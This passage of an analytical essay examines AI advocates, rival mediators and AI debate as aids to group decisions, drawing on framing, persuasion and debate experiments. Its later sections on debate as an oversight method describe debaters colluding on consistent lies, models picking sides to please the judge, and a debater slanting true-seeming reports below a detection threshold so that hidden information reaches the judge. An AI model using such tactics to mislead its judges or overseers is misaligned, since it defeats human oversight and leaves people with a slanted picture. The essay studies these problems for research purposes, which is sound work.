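Milgrom and Roberts take the parties' knowledge as given. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) ask who will gather the information, and argue that it can be easier to motivate two partisans than one neutral investigator.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there may be solid evidence for the clinic, the arts centre, both or neither. Searching for evidence for either plan takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. If the association receives evidence for only one plan, it builds that plan. If it receives evidence for both or neither, it leaves the site empty.

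A single investigator could search for evidence on both sides, but the association sees her report, not her effort, and can pay her only according to the decision. If it pays her when the site stays empty, she can do nothing and collect the money. If it pays her when either plan wins, searching on one side gives her a 50% chance of payment. Searching on both sides doubles her effort but still gives her a 50% chance, because she gets paid only if exactly one search succeeds. Once she has found evidence for the clinic, she would lose the payment if she found equally good evidence for the arts centre.

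Now suppose the association hires two advocates and pays each only if their own plan wins. The clinic's advocate wins if she finds evidence and her rival doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time. If she doesn't search, she never wins. A reward of four units would, on average, just cover the one unit of effort each advocate spends searching. Any higher reward gives both a reason to search, so the association learns about both plans.

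The result assumes that the evidence is genuine, that effort is costly and hard to observe, and that pay depends on the decision, not on the evidence itself. An association that could pay for each solid finding could hire a neutral investigator instead. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, extends the analysis to contracts that reward the information provided, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

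An AI mediator doesn't earn a fee, but its developers train it towards some target. The Habermas Machine is trained to write statements that participants rate highly, which doesn't obviously reward finding a consideration that would leave a group undecided. An advocate trained to find the best case for one plan would have a clearer target. But a second search takes a language model little extra computation, so a developer could simply instruct a single mediator to look on both sides. The argument for advocates is strongest where investigation is expensive, as with surveys, site visits or expert advice.

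### Unequal lawyers

Both economic arguments become weaker if one side can't afford to search. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, by Demougin and Deffains, presents a model in which the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. The inquisitorial procedure may still be better, because the state controls all spending on investigation. Under the adversarial procedure, each party's spending is limited by its private wealth, and Demougin and Deffains warn that the resulting inequalities could be large.

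The 1973 experiment avoided this problem because all the students could buy facts on the same terms. Suppose the partisan with the weak case could have afforded only ten facts, while her opponent still bought 17. She would have found 2.5 helpful facts against his 12.75, so only 16% of the facts the judge received would have favoured her. The check raised her share from 25% to 36% in the experiment, but in this case it would have lowered it.

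Matching budgets would not remove the problem entirely, because advocates also differ in skill, as the partisan interviewers did in 1980. More spending is not necessarily useful either. Parisi's *Rent-Seeking Through Litigation* models litigation as a contest in which each side chooses its spending to maximise its own return. Much of what one side spends in such a contest may only offset what the other spends.

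A group could give every faction the same AI advocate with the same computing budget, much as a state pays for public defenders. This would deal with unequal wealth, but advocates built on one model might share its blind spots. The group would also have to decide who counts as a faction. Ten members with an unusual objection might get their own advocate or have to share one with thirty people who disagree with them about most things.

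A group also can't judge the fairness of the arrangement by how satisfied people are. According to Diamond and Zeisel, Thibaut and Walker found that participants were happier when there were two lawyers, when the lawyers were on the clients' side, and when the clients chose them, while observers cared only that there were two. An audience might therefore approve of a pair of AI advocates even if the organisers had picked both.

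### A question fixed in advance

Opposing lawyers argue about a question that the law has already narrowed. The charge sets the limits in a criminal case, and the parties' written claims and defences, called pleadings, set out what they dispute in a civil case. Rules of evidence exclude some material, and the judge tells the jury which legal test to apply. Lawyers influence this by drafting the pleadings or proposing instructions, but they work within rules that neither side wrote. In the 1973 experiment, the researchers narrowed the question further by writing the case to depend on a single issue, whether the defendant's violent response was justified.

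A verdict also usually has two possible outcomes, and a majority cycle needs at least three. A jury that can choose between murder, manslaughter and acquittal is in a position closer to that of Pliny's Senate, and the judge's decision on whether to let it consider manslaughter matters a great deal. A residents' association starts with no charge and no judge. Advocates for the three plans have little reason to ask whether the members should build at all.

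Trials are also mostly about facts and liability. Damaska separates what happened, such as how fast a car was going, from whether the driver fell below the legal standard of care. A finding about the speed can be true or false, while a judgment about the standard can only be correct within a given set of legal rules. He adds that the two interact, because nobody can tell which facts matter without at least a tentative standard in mind.

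The legal standard gives opposing lawyers a common test of relevance, which the residents lack. If the residents all wanted to treat as many patients as possible, rival advocates could settle most of the argument with evidence. But the advocates might establish exactly what the clinic would cost and how many people it would treat, and the residents could still disagree about whether that matters more than having somewhere to hear music. Each advocate would then describe the site in the terms that favour its own plan.

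## What happens when people hear opposing frames

If the clinic's advocate talks about doctors and the arts centre's advocate talks about music, residents hear two frames for the same site. By the end of the 1990s, political scientists had shown many times that a single frame can change people's opinions. They have since run experiments in which people also hear the rival frame, as they would with AI advocates or rival mediators.

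### One question with two prefaces

Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, report a survey that asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. When the question began with the importance of free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence. The versions were assigned at random, so the opening caused the 40-point gap.

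This is a framing effect, a change in people's stated opinion that comes from changing which considerations a description brings forward. Chong and Druckman (2007), in a review called *Framing Theory*, explain it with a simple model in which an opinion is a weighted sum:

opinion = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …

Each v is how good or bad a person thinks the proposal is on one consideration, and each w is that consideration's weight. The weights add up to one. A frame changes the weights, whereas ordinary persuasion changes a v, for example by convincing someone that the rally will be peaceful.

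In an invented example, Ruth cares more about free speech and scores the rally +4 for speech and −2 for safety. Omar cares more about safety and scores it +2 for speech and −4 for safety. Suppose that a frame puts 80% of the weight on the consideration it emphasizes, and that hearing both frames splits the weight equally.

| What they hear | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Free speech only | +2.8 | +0.8 |
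| Risk of violence only | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Both | +1.0 | −1.0 |

Hearing only one of two opposing frames makes people agree with each other, and which side they agree on depends on the frame. When people hear both, each ends up on the side their own values favour.

Sniderman and Theriault found roughly this pattern in the rally experiment and in another on government spending for the poor. Some people heard one frame, some heard its opposite and some heard both. The spending frames were the chance for poor people to get ahead and the prospect of higher taxes. The answers of people who heard both frames fitted their existing principles more closely than those of people who heard only one. Sniderman and Theriault argued that earlier experiments had exaggerated how easily leaders can manipulate the public, because in real politics the other side usually gets to speak.

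This is the best evidence that a rival frame can check a mediator's framing power. It also complicates the idea that a mediator succeeds when it brings people together, since Ruth and Omar agreed only while they were hearing one side. Agreement rose among the Habermas Machine's groups, but the size of the rise doesn't show whether it came from good compromises or from everyone reading the question in the same terms.

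### Strong frames and weak ones

The rival frames in those surveys were about equally persuasive and were presented together. Chong and Druckman tested rival frames that differed in persuasiveness in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), which reports experiments on a hate group's rally and on a proposal to limit urban growth.

The researchers first pretested arguments about the growth proposal to see which ones people found persuasive. The strong argument in favour was that the proposal would preserve open space, and the strong argument against was that it would impose economic costs. A weak argument in favour was that denser building would create a sense of community, and a weak argument against was that voters weren't competent to decide such matters. The researchers then gave participants different combinations of these arguments, sometimes repeating one, and compared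 their opinions with those of a control group that read none.

Strong frames moved opinion and weak ones mostly didn't. Hearing a frame again added little. Two strong opposing frames left people's opinions close to the control group's. When people heard a strong frame and a weak opposing one, their opinions moved toward the strong frame, sometimes further than if they had heard it alone. A plausible explanation is that people who hear a weak objection conclude that no better one exists.

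Competition between frames doesn't always restore people's own views. If the clinic's advocate has a strong argument and the arts centre's advocate offers a poor one, the arts centre's supporters might do better with no advocate. Similarly, in the theory of adversarial trials, a second party helps only if it can search.

"Strong" here means only that people in a pretest found the argument convincing. Chong and Druckman warn that a strong frame isn't necessarily a sound one, since it can persuade by appealing to fear or prejudice. A contest between advocates will tend to select the most persuasive descriptions of the site, and these experiments give no evidence that those are also the most accurate.

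### The advantage of speaking last

Chong and Druckman dropped the second condition in *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), where participants received opposing messages either together or separated by days or weeks. One experiment was about the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law of 2001, and the other was again about urban growth.

Messages that arrived together neutralised one another, as before. When they arrived separately, most people gave much more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier message had faded. Whoever schedules the messages can therefore decide the result without changing their wording, which is agenda power applied to arguments instead of options. A resident could complain, as Pliny did about the order of votes in the Senate, if one mediator's summary arrived three weeks before the vote and its rival's arrived the night before.

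Some people form a judgement as they receive each message and remember the judgement. Others wait until somebody asks, then rely on whatever comes to mind. They favour recent messages, while people who judge as they go have much more stable opinions. Chong and Druckman's *Counter-Framing Effects*, a study of how a side should time and repeat its replies, found that people motivated to form strong opinions from an initial frame tend to defend them against later opposing frames.

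The last advocate to speak therefore has the advantage among residents who have barely thought about the site, while the first may have it among committed residents. An association can easily avoid both problems by releasing the summaries at the same time. That would be harder if the second mediator existed only to correct the first, because people who had made up their minds from the first summary would be the least likely to listen to the correction.

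### Subjects that neither side raises

Experimenters decide which frames compete, but advocates choose their own. In *The Strategy of Rhetoric* (1996), Riker studied how advocates chose during the campaign over ratifying the United States Constitution and proposed two regularities. Under the dominance principle, when one side has the advantage on a subject, the other side stops talking about it. Under the dispersion principle, when neither side has an advantage, both stop talking about it.

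Both principles follow if two sides are competing for a fixed number of votes, because each side can gain votes only from the other, so no subject can benefit both. Suppose that discussing a subject thoroughly would move five votes from the arts centre to the clinic. The clinic's advocate would gain five votes by raising it, and the arts centre's advocate would lose five by continuing the discussion. If discussing it would move no votes, each advocate would do better to spend the time on something else.

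Opponents who follow these principles talk past each other. Their audience can still weigh the arguments, as people in the rally experiment could weigh free speech against public safety, even though these are different subjects. But the opponents check each other's claims less. If the clinic's advocate exaggerates how many patients the clinic would treat, the arts centre's advocate may prefer to change the subject rather than spend time on the clinic's best topic.

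The dispersion principle is more troublesome because it covers drawbacks that both plans share, such as the loss of the old oak trees. Suppose a typical resident scores the clinic 2, the arts centre 1 and an empty site 0, and thinking about the trees would take 3 off both plans' scores. The clinic would still be one point ahead of the arts centre, so neither advocate would gain an advantage by mentioning the trees, but the resident would now prefer to leave the site empty. If neither advocate mentioned them, she would be left with the wrong answer by her own standards, even though the advocates have a strong incentive to attack each other. Somebody who brought up the trees to stop the building would be practising heresthetic.

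It is open to dispute how often rival candidates focus on different issues. *Avoidance or Engagement?* (Sigelman and Buell, 2004) found that the two main candidates in American presidential campaigns from 1960 to 2000 focused on largely the same issues. Voters, journalists and events raise subjects that candidates would prefer to avoid. Two AI advocates in a residents' association with no reporters would face less of this pressure, but the association could create some by letting members ask questions that both advocates have to answer.

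### Whether the contest drives people apart

Hearing both sides might also harden people's views. In a classic experiment, *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave 24 students who supported capital punishment and 24 who opposed it the same two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both reported that their views had become stronger.

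The result depends on students' own reports of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, instead randomly assigned people to read different evidence on gun control, the minimum wage or capital punishment, then compared the groups. People on both sides generally moved a little toward the evidence they read. So opposing evidence probably doesn't make most people more extreme, even if they judge it harshly.

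Party labels can outweigh the strength of competing arguments when people see the parties as polarised. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) tested this in experiments on oil drilling and immigration. Participants read arguments of varying strength and learned which party backed each position. When the description put the parties close together, people tended to follow the stronger argument. When it put them far apart, people tended to follow their own party, whichever argument was stronger, and were more confident in the opinions they formed.

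Giving each faction its own advocate has a serious problem, because an AI that openly speaks for the clinic's supporters gives the arts centre's supporters a reason to reject what it says before they have considered it. Sniderman and Theriault's respondents heard both frames from a neutral interviewer, who attributed neither to a party. Rival mediators are closer to that arrangement, since each writes for the whole group, though members might still come to see one as belonging to the other side.

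*Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on arguing with an AI and affective polarisation, the gap between how people feel about those who share their politics and those who don't. The researchers recruited 527 Americans and told them that the task was to collect data for training AI. Each person argued for or against their own view on a contested issue, such as postal voting. Most argued with a chatbot that took the other side, in either a competitive debate or a cooperative discussion, while 58 wrote an essay instead.

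Zhu and colleagues expected that playing devil's advocate would help most, as it had in classrooms. But people who defended their own view while the chatbot argued against it became less polarised than people who argued against their own view, by a small margin of 0.21 standard deviations. Their opinions on the issue also moved further towards the other side, by a similar margin. The researchers had also expected debate to backfire with people defending their own views, but found no significant difference between debate and discussion. Among these participants, polarisation fell from its starting level by 0.34 standard deviations after debates and 0.27 after discussions.

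The comparison with essays is less favourable to the chatbot. People who defended their own view against the chatbot became less polarised than people who did so in an essay, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). Across all the conditions, the chatbot had no general advantage over essays. Support for democratic norms also fell among people who defended their own view against the chatbot, relative to those who did so in an essay. Few people wrote essays, so none of these comparisons is very precise.

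People who had to argue against their own beliefs became less polarised after a discussion than after a debate, and showed more empathy for the other side. This would matter if an AI advocate asked members to rehearse the opposing case, and much less if it simply argued with them.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 people talked to a chatbot about a social issue to prepare for discussing it online with another person. One version of the chatbot always opposed what the person said, another always supported it, and a third gave both sides. People who talked to the opposing chatbot tended to trust it less but changed their opinions more. Those who talked to the supportive one used more agreeable language in the discussion that followed.

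Diamond and Zeisel suggested that people discount what an obvious partisan tells them. The opposing chatbot's users may have done so and still found its arguments hard to dismiss. If so, a group that picks advisers by trust could drop the adviser that would have changed its mind. The agreeable language is a point in favour of supportive advocates, since members who arrive calm may listen better, but 83 people across three chatbots is a small sample for conclusions on either point.

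In both experiments, one person talked with one AI. Neither had two AIs argue before an audience, so neither can show whether residents who listen to a debate react like residents who take part in one. A participant can press the chatbot on the point that bothers her, but a listener depends on the opposing advocate to do so, and Riker's principles give some reason to doubt that it will.

### When only one side has a strong advocate

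The framing experiments compared short arguments that researchers had written. An AI advocate would instead talk with each member, and recent evidence suggests that it would be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several commercial AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, people in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

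The human opponents were strong persuaders, including the top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and were paid for eight hours of research. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how the AI would have replied at any point in their earlier conversations. The figures below are points on the 100-point scale.

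| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best tournament entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did reliably better than the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of humans.

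Suppose a vote among the residents is tied, with 45 for the clinic and 45 for the arts centre. Each side sends an advocate to talk to the other side's supporters. The clinic's advocate is an AI that converts 48% of the people it talks to, and the arts centre's is an excellent human who converts 34%. The AI wins over 22 people and the human wins over 15, so the clinic now leads by 52 to 38, even though the merits of the two plans haven't changed.

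The calculation assumes that hearing one advocate doesn't change the effect of the other. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each person one persuader on one side, so they did not test the effect of hearing both. Chong and Druckman's results suggest an even larger gap if a weak reply can backfire. But a resident who has just heard a good objection might be harder to persuade, and we can't tell from these conversations which effect is stronger.

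Limiting the length and speed of an AI's replies might remove its advantage over human debaters. The coached debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers held the AI to human lengths and speeds, its lead over the debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

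This need not contradict Chong and Druckman's finding that the strength of a frame matters more than repetition, because repeating one argument is different from making 37 separate claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little, that more claims raise the odds of including the one a person cares about, or that people take a long list as a sign of a good case. Their data can't show which explanation is right. Under any of them, if an association limited both sides to the same number of words at the same pace, as courts and debating competitions limit speaking time, it would help a human advocate more than coaching did.

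Giving both sides an equally strong AI would remove the imbalance but could make overload worse. At the rates in this study, a resident who talked to both advocates would hear more than 70 factual claims in about half an hour. She would also struggle to tell which were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt it had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Nobody pointed out false claims in these conversations. An opposing advocate could do so, but the resident would then have to decide which of the two to believe.

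When the researchers asked 2,782 of the participants for their opinions again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. This is reassuring for a long campaign, but a residents' association votes once, and most of the effect would remain if an advocate reached members in the final week.

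All of this happened in text, with paid volunteers who had never met the persuader. A neighbour arguing for the arts centre in person, or someone the residents have known for years, could be more persuasive than a stranger over text, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

They also point out that equal access would not make the contest neutral, because the companies that build the strongest models can decide which positions those models will argue for. If both the association's advocates ran on a model trained by its maker to avoid criticising property developers, the residents could hear vigorous arguments for the clinic and for the arts centre but nothing about who would profit from the building work.

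## Two AIs argue before a human judge

A resident who has heard two persuasive advocates still has to decide which one to believe, and AI debate is a proposal for making that easier. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, who picks a winner, and developers train both systems to win. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested this as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't check for themselves.

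### The rules of the game

Developers often train an AI system by having people rate its answers, but this stops working when an answer contains a mistake the raters can't see. A second system could point out the mistake, but it might be wrong too, so the first needs a chance to reply. Irving and colleagues turned this exchange into a game.

Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each system trains by playing against a copy of itself, as programs that play chess and Go do. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, because training should have made honest answers the winning ones.

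In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

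A debate follows one path through the huge tree of possible arguments and replies, so the judge never hears a full list of points for and against each place. If both debaters always choose the reply that most weakens the other's case, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

Counting prime numbers shows why debate could work. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2²⁰, which is about a million. The judge can test whether one number is prime but can't test a million. Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. If both play perfectly, Bob wins exactly when Alice's total is false. In complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed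 to solve them, a judge with limited time can use perfectly played debates to settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Checking one system's answers only reaches the class NP, which is probably much smaller.

Ordinary arguments don't split this neatly, so the proposal depends on a claim that Irving and colleagues present as something to test, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, two well-matched debaters should both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but then the game would no longer be zero-sum, and the debaters could collude on consistent lies. The researchers also worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear.

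Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, asked whether the claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception. Both doubts apply to a group choosing what to build.

### Debate against a single adviser

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels, the judge picked the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time. The figure dropped to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong one. About half of the improvement came from making the liar commit to one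 answer.

Experiments with written arguments usually compare debate with a setup called consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assign the AI the correct answer in half of the cases.

Early results were mixed. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, report that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy on hard reading questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Judges became less accurate when the single adviser was made more persuasive, but more accurate when the debaters were. The debaters in these experiments could read a text that the judge could not. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that,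 without such a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting judges answer the question on their own.

### Judges who already have a view

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a subject people had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether 121 claims about the disease were true. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. In each debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, one that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Both cited sources, and the judge could question either. In the single-adviser condition, one copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

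| Judges | Who they heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Two debaters | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | One adviser | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Two debaters | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | One adviser | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. A single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, so they finished 15.2 points behind those who had heard a debate. Sceptics finished 4.7 points higher after a debate than after hearing one adviser, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Sceptics in the debate sessions had also started 2.7 points ahead, which is more than half of the final gap. The experiment is therefore good evidence that debate helps sceptics, but weak evidence that it helps them more than a single adviser does.

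Among mainstream judges, debate mostly protected answers that were already right. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of single-adviser sessions and 8.6% of debates. When they started out right and the single adviser argued against them, only 39.5% were still right at the end, compared with 60.9% of sceptics in the same situation.

Judges also had a better sense of their own accuracy after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident people say they are and whether they turn out to be right. Lower is better, and someone who always claims to be 50% sure scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, which is worse than always claiming to be 50% sure.

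### Correcting beliefs about unfamiliar subjects

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study, with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. About half of the participants in each condition started with a false general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two specific statements, read or took part in one session in which Claude Opus 4.5 acted as the debaters or the adviser, and then chose again.

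| Who decided, and after what | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals, after a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Individuals, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups, by simple vote after a debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Groups, by weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three improvements after debates were statistically significant, and the small drop after a single adviser was not. But the people who read a debate happened to start ten points below those who heard one adviser, which left them more room to improve. The final scores were about nine points apart, and chance could easily produce that gap between groups of 92 and 80 people, the sizes that fit the reported percentages. The COVID-19 experiment is stronger evidence for the direct comparison with a single adviser.

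In another condition, people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over, because this score was close to the 57.6% for people who judged the statement they had just read about. The estimate is too imprecise to be much evidence either way.

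Carro and colleagues tested one of the remedies that Irving and colleagues had suggested for biased judges, a majority vote among several of them. For this, they pooled judgments they had already collected, and in a weighted version they gave more influence to people who said they were more confident. If two judges are 30% sure of one answer and a third is 80% sure of the other, the third judge wins. This can work because confident judges were right more often. Among judgments made with at least 75% confidence after a debate, 74.0% were correct, compared with 61.3% overall. Letting small groups discuss the debate for a few minutes did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

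A residents' association could not safely copy the weighted vote. Participants in the study had no stake in the answers, but anyone who wanted the clinic would have a reason to claim complete certainty. The Habermas Machine collects rankings from people partly to avoid this problem.

Debate was less reliable when AI systems did the judging, which matters because developers would probably use AI judges to save human time. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that just missed statistical significance. A small open model, Gemma-3-4b, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and the larger models probably knew the relevant facts already.

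Panels of AI judges also tended to follow the majority, whether or not it was right. When three copies of one model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy dropped from 49.0% to 44.0%. A group that lets an AI panel pick between two mediators' summaries might therefore get a confident choice that is no better than a single model's.

### When the single adviser is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half of the time is a convenient baseline for an experiment, but people rarely consult one like that. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) used a more realistic adviser in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, including the belief that an AI is probably right.

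In one experiment, 192 people each got four hard questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. Participants could question an older OpenAI chatbot, knowing that it was right most of the time. When asked directly, it was right on three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read arguments that the chatbot had written for both answers.

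Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. Participants who read both were 73% correct at the end and the others 69%, while the chatbot alone was 75% correct. But people who had read both sides moved less towards the chatbot's answer, and they were more accurate in the cases where it was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs repeating. Reading both sides also gave people a worse sense of their own accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329, the opposite of the result for the COVID-19 claims.

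A rival AI helps more when the first one is often wrong. In an invented example, 85% of people reach the right answer when a lone AI adviser is right, and 30% do when it is wrong. With an opponent, people defer less to the adviser, so these figures become 80% and 50%.

| How often the adviser is wrong | Correct with the adviser alone | Correct with an opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 57.5% | 65.0% |
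| One time in four | 71.3% | 72.5% |
| One time in ten | 79.5% | 77.0% |

With these numbers, the opponent helps only if the adviser is wrong more than one time in five. An association can't easily tell which row applies to it, because nobody has a correct summary of its members' views to check the adviser's against. The case for a rival mediator would be strongest on subjects where earlier summaries have left people out.

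In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked an AI's answers by searching online and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who research a mediator's summary may start from its framing and find material that fits it.

### Advocates that lean the other way

A debate also needs two sides that hold different positions. Carro and colleagues expected that debaters trained to be truthful might converge on the same position and only word it differently, so they required each debater to keep to one general line of argument. For example, one specific question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. The debater defending the false statement had to argue throughout as if such aircraft had never existed.

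Without a similar rule, the arts centre's advocate might concede that a clinic is more useful and argue for a clinic with a concert room. The rule prevents this, but somebody has to write the position each advocate defends, and that person controls how the faction's case is framed. If the faction's members write it, they keep that control.

Even an advocate that keeps defending its assigned side may argue better for some sides than for others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, using moral and political questions with no correct answer, such as whether to break the law or break a promise. They put each question to four AI models five times, tried different wordings, and kept the 145 questions on which each model's answer stayed the same when the wording changed. They treated that answer as the model's leaning. When the models debated one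 another, all four were more persuasive when they defended the side that matched their leaning.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the judge, also an AI model, shared the debaters' leanings. In the simultaneous debates it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing, so it probably had leanings too. If it leaned the same way as the debaters, the side they favored would tend to win even without better arguments. A second AI judge, which compared single arguments without seeing whole debates, rated the arguments that went against a model's leaning as clearer and more relevant. The paper suggests that arguing against a leaning may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. An experiment with human judges would help to separate these explanations.

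A faction could lose for reasons that have nothing to do with its case. Suppose the association gives both sides an advocate built on the same model, and the model picks the clinic whenever anyone asks it which plan is better. The arts centre's supporters then have an advocate that favours the other plan. Irving and colleagues thought that using the same system for both debaters would make them equally strong. That ensures equal skill in general, but it can leave one side weaker on a particular question, and a bigger computing budget for both sides won't fix it.

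The association could check for this by asking several models about the plans, in varied wording, before assigning any of them. It could then give each faction a model that favors its plan, unless every available model prefers the clinic. People with unusual views are the most likely to be left without a matching model, since models will have learned from less text written by people who share those views.

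Letting advocates choose their own side would not solve the problem. Irving and colleagues saw free choice as an advantage because no debater has to defend a falsehood. But in the 2025 experiment, models that leaned one way often chose the other side if it suited the judge described to them. Two advocates who knew what most residents wanted might both argue for it, leaving nobody to argue for the minority.

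### True claims that add up to a slant

An honest debate with a correct verdict can still leave the judge with a slanted picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater arguing that it is unsafe can choose evidence that also points to neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge then reaches the right verdict but also forms a view about who is to blame, which nobody asked about. The opponent has little reason to object, because it can only win by showing that the bridge is safe.

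They also worked this out in a mathematical model of debate. At each step, one debater reports a probability, and the opponent can successfully challenge the report only if it is wrong by more than some threshold. The debater can push every report slightly in one direction and stay under the threshold, which hardly changes its chance of winning. But the information the transcript carries about the hidden message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling, where Δ is the size of each push and T is the number of steps. A debater that halves its pushes can therefore make up for it with four times as many steps.

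A partial remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average of many reports. Honest errors mostly cancel out in an average, but a steady push in one direction doesn't, so the smallest push the opponent can catch shrinks with the square root of the number of reports. With 100 reports, the opponent can catch a push about a tenth as large as it could with one. The judge has more to check as a result.

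This remedy needs a correct value to compare each report with. There is no correct way to divide attention between waiting times and concerts, so nobody could calculate how far an advocate had drifted from it. The result also comes from a model, with no human judges, and people may forget or ignore many small hints. Still, the result describes a kind of framing power that remains even if every statement is true and the right side wins.

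### If debaters could challenge the question

In all the experiments with people, researchers fixed the question and both possible answers before anyone argued. Carro and colleagues wrote all one hundred pairs of statements themselves and did not have experts check them. Even the moral dilemmas, which had no correct answer, came with two options. The original proposal lets debaters choose their own answers, but somebody else still sets the question. Debate as researchers have tested it can show that an advocate is wrong about the clinic, but it gives nobody a way to object that the choice should not be between the clinic and the arts centre.

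Allowing either advocate to argue for leaving the site empty would change little. Like the loss of the oak trees, that option counts against both plans, so neither advocate has a reason to raise it. Allowing the argument would matter only if someone gained by making it, such as a third debater whose job is to challenge the question itself.

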